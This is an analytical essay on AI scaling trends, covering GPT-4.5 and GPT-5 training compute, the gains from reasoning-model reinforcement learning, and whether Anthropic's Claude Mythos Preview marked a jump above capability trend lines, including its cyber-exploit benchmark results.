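Epoch's main explanation is that later training had become a cheaper way to improve models than pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. Researchers then found reasoning methods that made tripling the later training at least as useful as tripling the pretraining, for an extra $4 million instead of $400 million. Epoch estimates that the new methods could match GPT-4.5's performance with a tenth of the pretraining, or $20 million.

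Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Reinforcement learning on a very large model is slow and needs many experiments, good training problems take time to collect, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

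A hundredfold price advantage cannot last long. Epoch cites an estimate that companies could increase this later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of the pretraining budget to match it in eight months, after which tripling it would cost as much as tripling pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made the same forecast, writing that pretraining "isn't dead" and was only waiting for reasoning to catch up.

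### The chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP

The Transformer article adds a physical reason. Had GPT-5 kept to the old pattern, it would have needed at least 10^27 FLOP. At 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, that is about 29 million chip-days:

10^27 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 29 million

A 90-day run would therefore occupy about 320,000 H100s. Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a similar answer. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of the older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP is 48 times as large and an H100 is about three times as fast, which makes 400,000 chips. (Transformer's own figure of 800,000 is for 100 times GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.)

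Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. By one estimate, 44% of its computing power went on serving customers, which would leave the equivalent of 280,000 chips. A 10^27 FLOP training run would have taken all of them for more than three months and stopped every experiment. You put the minimum at 200,000 chips, but the run would then last nearly five months at the same efficiency.

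So a hundredfold jump was out of reach in early 2025. The shortage doesn't explain a smaller run, though, because OpenAI had already managed one the size of GPT-4.5. The smaller run must be mainly due to time pressure and the gains available for less compute.

The shortage was also brief, at least for whoever had the largest data centre. Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single data centre could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 each month. That is over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to finish a 10^27 FLOP run in under two and a half months.

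### "Hitting a wall"

Many journalists read GPT-5 as a sign that progress was running out. New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected these headlines and replied that people were judging GPT-5 against rival models a few months old, whereas they remembered GPT-4 as a leap because they had compared it with much older technology.

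New Scientist's reporter defended his claim with two benchmarks, including HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3 solved no problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. But GPT-4 left only 33 points to gain, so GPT-5 could not have repeated the 67-point leap, and it gained four-fifths of what remained. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is clear on harder tests. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

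On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain of 24.2 points in 29 months, or 10 a year. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and the frontier has gained 14 a year since September 2024. A rate between the two is expected because the period spans both. The critics' comparison starts from o1, which makes the gain 7.3 points in eight months. The current trend would give about 9, so GPT-5 was slightly below trend, but by less than the usual error in a score. If progress had hit a wall, the gain would have been near zero, while a step change would have required a gain well above 9 points.

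Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete described similar figures as a relative slowdown, while noting that the second interval was five months shorter. The slowdown disappears after adjusting for that difference, since the horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second. METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4, which makes the second increase even larger.

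Still, the disappointed users had a point. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, reported that testers he trusted agreed the model was an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no real gain in mathematical work. Part of the advance was in efficiency, which such testers might not notice. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 outperformed its earlier reasoning model o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. None of this is strong evidence about the returns to size, because GPT-5 was probably not a larger training run than GPT-4.5.

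### Llama 4 Behemoth and other large models

Meta also had trouble with a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it announced in April 2025 while still training it. Epoch's preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times that of GPT-4. Meta first delayed the release to June. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported a further delay to "fall or later". Some employees doubted that the model improved enough on earlier ones to justify a release, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta had finished the training but held the model back for "poor internal performance", and that teams then stopped testing it. Meta had still not released it as of April 2026, according to the software company Codersera.

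Behemoth is fairly weak evidence against scale. It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and Meta's executives blamed the team that built it. The smaller Llama 4 models also did badly, which suggests a problem with the whole family. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta then reorganised its AI research and that its next model, Muse Spark, was competitive with the leading models on the company's own tests.

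Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, the planned larger model of its 3.5 series, as The Decoder noted. xAI did release its large models, including Grok 3, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 22 times as much as GPT-4 and the most of any model on its list. Its successor, Grok 4, had more pretraining data than any other model, according to Transformer, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Companies usually withhold large models that disappoint, so outsiders cannot check whether a model fell below the scaling curve or cost too much for what it did.

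### A case against pretraining alone

GPT-4.5 failed as a product because it cost many times more than models that beat it at mathematics and much programming. Its results are also evidence against the belief that a larger pretraining run is enough to put a model ahead at everything. Ten times the compute gave it wide knowledge and made it better at conversation, but a much smaller model with reasoning training did better on tasks whose answers can be checked. In early 2025, more pretraining was a poor use of a company's next million dollars.

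The case against scale in general is much weaker. GPT-4.5 clearly improved on GPT-4o, and in the one direct comparison with an earlier trend, its performance matched that trend. The reasoning methods that outperformed it also use more compute, both in later stages of training and in generating each answer.

This history is consistent with each reading of Sutton's essay. Those who take the essay as support for ever larger language models can say that the chips were late and pretraining has only paused. On Amodei's broader reading, nothing went wrong, since reinforcement learning is another general method that improves with compute. Sutton's own doubts fit GPT-4.5 well, which imitates human text and was overtaken by models that also learn from trying problems. But those models began with the same kind of pretraining, which he distrusts.

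Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told the publication Transformer that xAI had tried to spend its way to a result with Grok, and that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy". Sutton might not disagree, because his essay is about which algorithms make good use of growing compute. A fair test of size would give a small and a very large model the same reinforcement learning and time to answer. OpenAI said at launch that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but it replaced GPT-4.5 without publishing that comparison.

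## Reasoning models: a jump from a different kind of training

The reasoning models that outscored GPT-4.5 got their lead from a late stage of training that used little compute at first. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74.4% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the likely starting point for o1 and thinks the new stage probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

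### How a model learns to reason at length

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a stock of problems whose answers a program can check. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model attempts each problem several times. Before each final answer it writes out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program marks each final answer right or wrong.
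3. The training algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts slightly more probable and those of failed attempts slightly less probable.
4. The adjusted model starts on a new batch of problems.

Epoch AI reports that Microsoft's small model Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 of these rounds, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. In simplified form, a common method called GRPO gives each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the average for that problem. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be hard, but pretraining must have made the model good enough to solve them occasionally.

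The program ignores the intermediate steps, so the developer doesn't have to specify how the model should reason. If attempts that include checking the arithmetic succeed more often, checking becomes more common and the answers get longer. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. A longer answer helps because the model can reread what it has written and does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens gets about a hundred times as much computation as one of 100.

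A developer can now use more compute for this training or let the finished model use more on each problem, by writing a longer chain of thought or making several attempts. o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Extra attempts help little when a model is seldom right, so the training had to come first.

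### One jump in two releases

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the two largest steps between GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026 came with these models. The table, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 data, shows the record-setting models around that time.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Gain over the last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
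| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

The other fifteen steps in the full series range from 0.3 to 3.2 points. In Epoch AI's slightly earlier edition of the index, o1-preview scored 135.9, just below the smaller o1-mini released the same day. Since o1-preview was an early version of o1, the two steps are best read as one jump that OpenAI released in two parts. The jump raised the record from 130.0 to 142.7 in six months, compared with the 3 points expected at the old rate of 6 points a year. This is a step change even if each score is off by a few points.

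Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models show both a level shift and a change in slope. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line was also more than twice as steep, so the gap had widened to 8.3 points by the end of February 2025.

The date of the break is less certain. An Epoch AI analysis that didn't separate the two kinds of model dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. The April date may be early because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen in advance to reach o1's score. Epoch AI also warns that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, so the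 trend alone can't show which mattered most.

DeepSeek's models come closer to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, or about a year's progress at the rate before reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining V3. The gain may understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 had learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1. On the other hand, R1's training also included some imitation of good answers.

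Epoch AI also estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, using a curve it fitted to the compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's models. On a set of hard science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Comparisons across other benchmarks and models centred on ten times, with a range from one to a hundred. As a rough check, GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, scored 137.6 on the index, one point more than o1-mini had scored over five months earlier.

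Part of this gain comes from longer answers, which make each use more expensive. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Epoch could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extra inference compute. The two contributed about equally, assuming that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. But even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain that Epoch credits to training also comes from longer answers.

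The gains were broad but very uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores improved little on tests of creative writing or of identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI's testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some language tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, observed that o1 makes far fewer mistakes when a task's intermediate steps resemble those in its training.

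### What the straight lines cost

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME score, one against training compute and one against inference compute. The points in both lie close to a straight line, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along them multiply the compute by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes. Ord worked out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each chart covers a hundredfold increase. Across that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

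Both lines have the log-linear form that Amodei described for reinforcement learning. The gain is about 30 points per tenfold increase for inference compute and about half that for reinforcement learning, so the compute needed for a given improvement is:

| Improvement in score | Inference compute | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.2× | 4.6× |
| 30 points | 10× | 100× |
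| 60 points | 100× | 10,000× |

Each further ten points from reinforcement learning requires multiplying total compute by 4.6. In a rise from 20% to 80%, the last ten points use almost four-fifths of the total compute. The lines also can't continue forever, because a score can't exceed 100%.

OpenAI's launch presentation for o3 extended the training curve. Over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, three for o1 and one more for o3, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%, and the slope stayed about the same. On the ECI, o3 gained 4.4 points over o1 in the four months between their releases, close to the 4.6 predicted by the trend for reasoning models. The tenfold increase in this kind of training therefore kept o3 on that trend but did not lift it above.

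### Grok 4 and the end of cheap increases

Ord argues, as Epoch does in its account of GPT-5, that developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning only because they started with so little of it. The table shows how the cost of a tenfold increase grows as reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
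|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 9.2× |

xAI seems to have reached equality first. Ord describes a chart from its launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that drew the compute for reinforcement learning about as large as the compute for pretraining. xAI trained the model on 200,000 GPUs. On the index Grok 4 scored 146.9, against 139.1 for Grok 3 and 141.0 for Grok 3 mini, a small reasoning model from the same February. That is a large gain for xAI, but it only drew level with o3, which was three months old, and it was 2 points below the trend line. Other companies might have got more out of the same compute, so Grok 4 is one discouraging case and doesn't establish a general limit.

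Ord then estimates how much compute another full generation would take. He starts from an earlier estimate that matching the old hundredfold increase in pretraining compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres the size of the original and running them on five years of the world's electricity production.

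A plausible reason for such poor returns is that reinforcement learning gives the model one piece of feedback after thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining corrects it on every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. In October 2025, he wrote that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, but he expected cheap scaling to end there. Developers could still add inference compute, but he thought this gives a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent.

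### The replies and the record since

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-to-100 ratio, which rests on a few points read off charts without numbers. Ord also checked his rule against the finding that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That fits only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did. Epoch also cites an experiment in which a newer method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and better methods and more varied problems have probably improved the returns since.

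If the slope has doubled, a jump the size of a GPT generation would need 1,000 times the compute instead of a million times. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute grows about fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning compute cannot grow faster than that for long once it makes up half of the total. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes five years and a millionfold increase takes ten. So the wait is half as long if Epoch's objection is right, but Ord is still right that nobody can repeat the increases of 2024 and 2025 at their original speed.

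Epoch has a better answer to his claim about intelligence, which is that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, though largely because they can now make good use of longer answers. Later models also need fewer tokens for the same result. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to solve the same share. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

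Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that progress might slow once reinforcement learning caught up with the rest of training, but no slowdown had appeared by September 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year in both periods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, close to the trend line's 165.3 when OpenAI released the model. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

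These figures are stronger evidence against a general slowdown than against Ord's account of its cause, because developers could have kept up the pace by other means. Five of the thirteen reasoning models that set records are OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more inference compute. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, and the gap grew to 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each difference is within the error of the scores, but the direction is what Ord would expect. OpenAI's main line, excluding the pro versions, gained 11.1 points in the eleven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 12 a year. That is slower than the record as a whole but twice the rate before reasoning models.

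### Search and learning without a larger model

Reasoning models fit Sutton's essay closely in one respect, which is that they combine his two methods, search and learning, and their results improved with more compute for each. OpenAI's model found useful habits for solving competition problems by trial and error, without OpenAI having to write down rules, much as the Go programs in Sutton's essay learned by playing against themselves.

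This case counts against reading Sutton's essay as a prediction about model size. The smaller o1-mini matched o1-preview on the day both came out, and o3-mini, another small model, came within about a point of o1 six weeks after o1's release. R1 gained 6.6 points over V3 at the same size. Extra training compute doesn't explain the jump either, since the new stage added so little of it. Researchers found a better method, and compute then made it stronger. Sutton's examples follow the same order, but the essay doesn't provide a way to predict when the next method will arrive.

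Sutton's doubts about human data are harder to reconcile with these results. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice. But reasoning models needed that start, because a model that never solves a problem gets no training signal from it, and pretraining on human text makes the first successes possible. People also had to supply many of the problems and the programs that check the answers. Sutton could reply that this dependence will hold reasoning models back once they need to learn things that nobody has written down. Neither AIME nor the index can test that, because people already know the answers to the questions in both.

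## Claude Mythos Preview: a new tier above the trend line

Reasoning models brought a jump in capability without a larger model. The next candidate for a jump, Claude Mythos Preview, was a larger model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and the *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. This is the strongest recent case for the claim that larger models still bring step changes.

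Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, with very little human help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for security work.

### A larger model of unknown size

Shortly before the launch, a misconfigured website exposed internal Anthropic documents about the model. Mowshowitz, in *AI #162*, quotes Peter Wildeford's summary, which describes Mythos as a fourth tier, larger and more expensive than Opus. Wildeford thought it probably came from a larger pretraining run followed by similar later training. He added that nobody yet knew how much extra pretraining would help, and that it was too early to change any forecasts.

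Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute. The best-known guess comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes his speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP to train. That would be about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

The article points out that 10^27 FLOP is also roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts. A simple check agrees. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's training compute in March 2023 gives, three years later:

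2.1 × 10^25 × 4³ ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

If Greenblatt is right, Mythos Preview was an ordinary size for a leading model at the time. It could still have been a sudden increase for Anthropic, but nobody outside the company knows how much compute Opus 4.6 took to train.

### Five months ahead on Anthropic's own index

Anthropic measured the jump on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. It uses Epoch's method and data on about 300 models, mostly Epoch's, but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic then took the models that had set a company record, each at its best setting, and fitted a line through the eight records up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. In time, that is a lead of:

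5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5 months

In June, Anthropic put Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The old trend line was at about 153.1 on the day of the announcement, so even the bottom of the interval is about 3 points above it.

Anthropic calculates this interval by refitting the index on random samples of its benchmarks, which can't show how an entirely different set would change the result. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends mainly on the few that aren't. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and says another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

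### How the choice of break changes the speed-up

Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had sped up. It picked a date as the break, fitted one line before it and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of the breaks that Anthropic tried:

| Assumed break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
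|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28× |

These slopes come from the first version of the index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that this version set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points, which Anthropic corrected in its report on Opus 4.7. The slopes therefore don't match the later figure of 13.6. Stretching the scale would multiply both slopes equally, leaving the speed-up unchanged.

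Moving the break by one model barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. This is because the method explains the jump as a steeper climb, and the climb has to cover the same extra height in whatever time has passed since the break. As a rough rule:

speed-up ≈ 1 + (months ahead of the old trend ÷ months since the break)

Mythos Preview was 5.1 months ahead of the trend line. If the faster rate began with Opus 4.6, two months earlier, progress sped up by a factor of about 3.6. If it began with Opus 4.5, 4.4 months earlier, the factor is 2.2, and if it began a year earlier, it is only 1.4. Anthropic's own figures differ because they use the earlier scores and because the fitted line also has to pass close to any models in between, but they too show a smaller speed-up the earlier the faster rate is assumed to have begun.

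Placing the break at Opus 4.6 leaves only two models on the later line, so the result depends heavily on the gap between their dates. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rough rule would give 2.4 instead of 3.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gets its title from multiplying the two months by 4.28, although its author thinks the jump is probably an outlier. Neither 3.6 nor 4.28 is a measured rate of progress, because a single jump can't show whether the trend has changed.

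### Opus 4.7 returns to the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several key benchmarks. On Anthropic's index, it was 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the error. Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was also on the line, and Anthropic (2026) said it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

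Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are close enough in age for a fair comparison of tiers. Their scores differ by 4.8 points, or about four months of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, used this gap as a rough measure of what Anthropic gained from the larger tier.

A gap of this size between tiers is not unusual. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 are 4 points apart on the public index. Scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, but both indexes rise about 14 points a year, so the gaps are probably similar. If so, adding a tier at the top would raise a company's record once, by roughly one such gap. To repeat the jump, the company would have to add yet another tier.

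### The next models of the tier

The models that followed are a better test of whether the trend had become steeper. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to everyone, which it says are the same underlying model. Opus 5 came out on 24 July. The table projects Mythos Preview's score of 158.9 forward at the old rate and at the two faster ones.

| Model | AECI score | 95% interval | At the old rate | At 1.86× | At 4.28× |
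|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 161.3 | 163.3 | 169.0 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 162.9 | 166.4 | 176.1 |

The old rate predicts Mythos 5 almost exactly and Opus 5 to within a point, so a fourfold speed-up doesn't fit either model. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was on the old trend line, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

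A level shift is therefore the simplest explanation of these scores. But the projections at 1.86 times the old rate also fall inside both intervals, so a milder speed-up remains possible. METR's later estimate of 1.9, which draws on unreleased models, is consistent with such a speed-up. Anthropic saw no further change of slope at Opus 5 but called the picture "not conclusive".

Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend line. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that it matched the larger tier at half the price, three and a half months after Mythos Preview.

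### Near the trend on the public index

The technology writer Ramez Naam and Gary Marcus objected that Mythos Preview is close to the trend on the public index. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. The article's author had not verified the conversion and noticed that the score for Claude 3 Opus, an older model, didn't match the public one.

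*How good is Mythos?* tested the objection more carefully. Its author estimated the missing public score in three ways:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the trend | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only benchmarks that Epoch uses and Anthropic reported | 160.4 | about 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, with a few more benchmarks | 161.5 | about 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
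| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The same author puts the lead at five to seven months on Anthropic's index. The highest of the three public estimates depends most on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and falls by 0.9 points without it. Mythos Preview did especially well on these problems, but it may have memorised some of the solutions. Anthropic used an AI judge to estimate the probability that the model had memorised each one, and the median was 42%.

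Anthropic's starting point explains most of the difference between the two indexes. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index in February, when Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 157.2, so Anthropic was behind the field. By 7 April the line had reached 159.6. Mythos Preview's estimated score of 160.4 to 161.5 means Anthropic gained 5.4 to 6.5 points in two months, while the trend gained 2.4. Of the extra gain, 2.2 points closed the gap to the line, and the remaining 1 to 2 points put Anthropic above it.

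*How good is Mythos?* also questions which date to count from. Epoch normally counts a model from the day it becomes available to the public, and Mythos Preview was never publicly available. By this rule, the tier's first entry is Fable 5 in June, which was only half a point above the public trend. Its score may slightly understate the tier's capability, because Fable 5's safeguards make its behaviour a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. On Anthropic's index, the underlying model was still about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line. Counting from June therefore removes most of the lead over other companies but none of Anthropic's jump above its own trend.

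Naam and Marcus are right that Mythos Preview was not a large step for the field as a whole. But Mowshowitz has good reason to compare Claude models only with each other when judging what a larger tier adds. Rival companies use other methods, and several of the public records belong to OpenAI's "pro" versions.

### Longer tasks

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated a 50% time horizon of "at least 16hrs", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Estimates this long are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a jump.

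METR can measure the 80% horizon better, because it falls among shorter tasks. It rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, or about 1.4 doublings. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from METR's chart that this horizon had been doubling every three to four months. At that rate, 1.4 doublings would take four to six months. The models came out two months apart, so Mythos Preview was two to four months early by this measure.

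That is a smaller lead than on Anthropic's index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted Mythos Preview's time horizons from its AECI score, using the close relation between the two in earlier models. It predicted a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which is within METR's wide interval, but an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, far above the 3.1 hours METR found. The index may overstate the jump, or the version METR tested may have been weaker than the final one.

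Other outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem that they thought would take an experienced engineer several days to a week, even in simplified form. The model rediscovered four of the five key ideas, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Mythos Preview still lacked judgement about which of its ideas were good, and it drew overconfident conclusions. The testers also warned that the task was unusually easy to check, which is the kind of work AI does best.

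### Attacks on computer networks

Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at hacking, and its hacking results look the most like a leap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs an exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 never finished and completed 16 steps on average.

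The number of completed attacks exaggerates the difference. Opus 4.6 got through 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. When a model has to succeed at every step, a modest gain in reliability can turn almost certain failure into regular success. If each of 32 steps succeeds independently 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in about 3% of attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 96% raises that to about 27%.

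Ten attempts are also very few. If the two models were equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still get all three successes about one time in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts at a fifth to a quarter of the price per token. AISI says its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. No model had completed AISI's harder exercise, Cooling Tower.

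Two estimates that combine cybersecurity results differ widely. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the results from AISI, Microsoft and the CyberGym benchmark, and placed Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed it about seven months ahead, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Epoch's benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, which are programs that turn a known flaw into a working attack. The other estimate covers a wider range of skills with fewer tests. Mythos Preview may well be a large advance in building exploits and an ordinary one in other cybersecurity skills.

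Anthropic's later tests support this. On ExploitBench, a model has to attack 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 twelve days apart, so comparing them is again fair.

| Model | Complete exploits | Average stages reached, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Opus 5 | 99 | 10.1 |
| Mythos 5 | 132 | 10.8 |

Mythos 5 produced 66 times as many complete exploits as Opus 4.8 but reached only about twice as many stages on average, which is still a big improvement on such hard problems. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so a model outside the largest tier can apparently gain most of this skill through general improvement.

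### Human research or a larger pretraining run

Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It kept the details secret for commercial reasons, though it gave outside reviewers more information. The company had an interest in crediting humans, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one.

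An employee survey makes the conclusion harder to judge. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain already speeds up progress about 1.75 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it isn't clear what Anthropic means by productivity. In any case, the survey figure is relevant to the models that Mythos Preview could help build and isn't evidence of how Anthropic built Mythos Preview.

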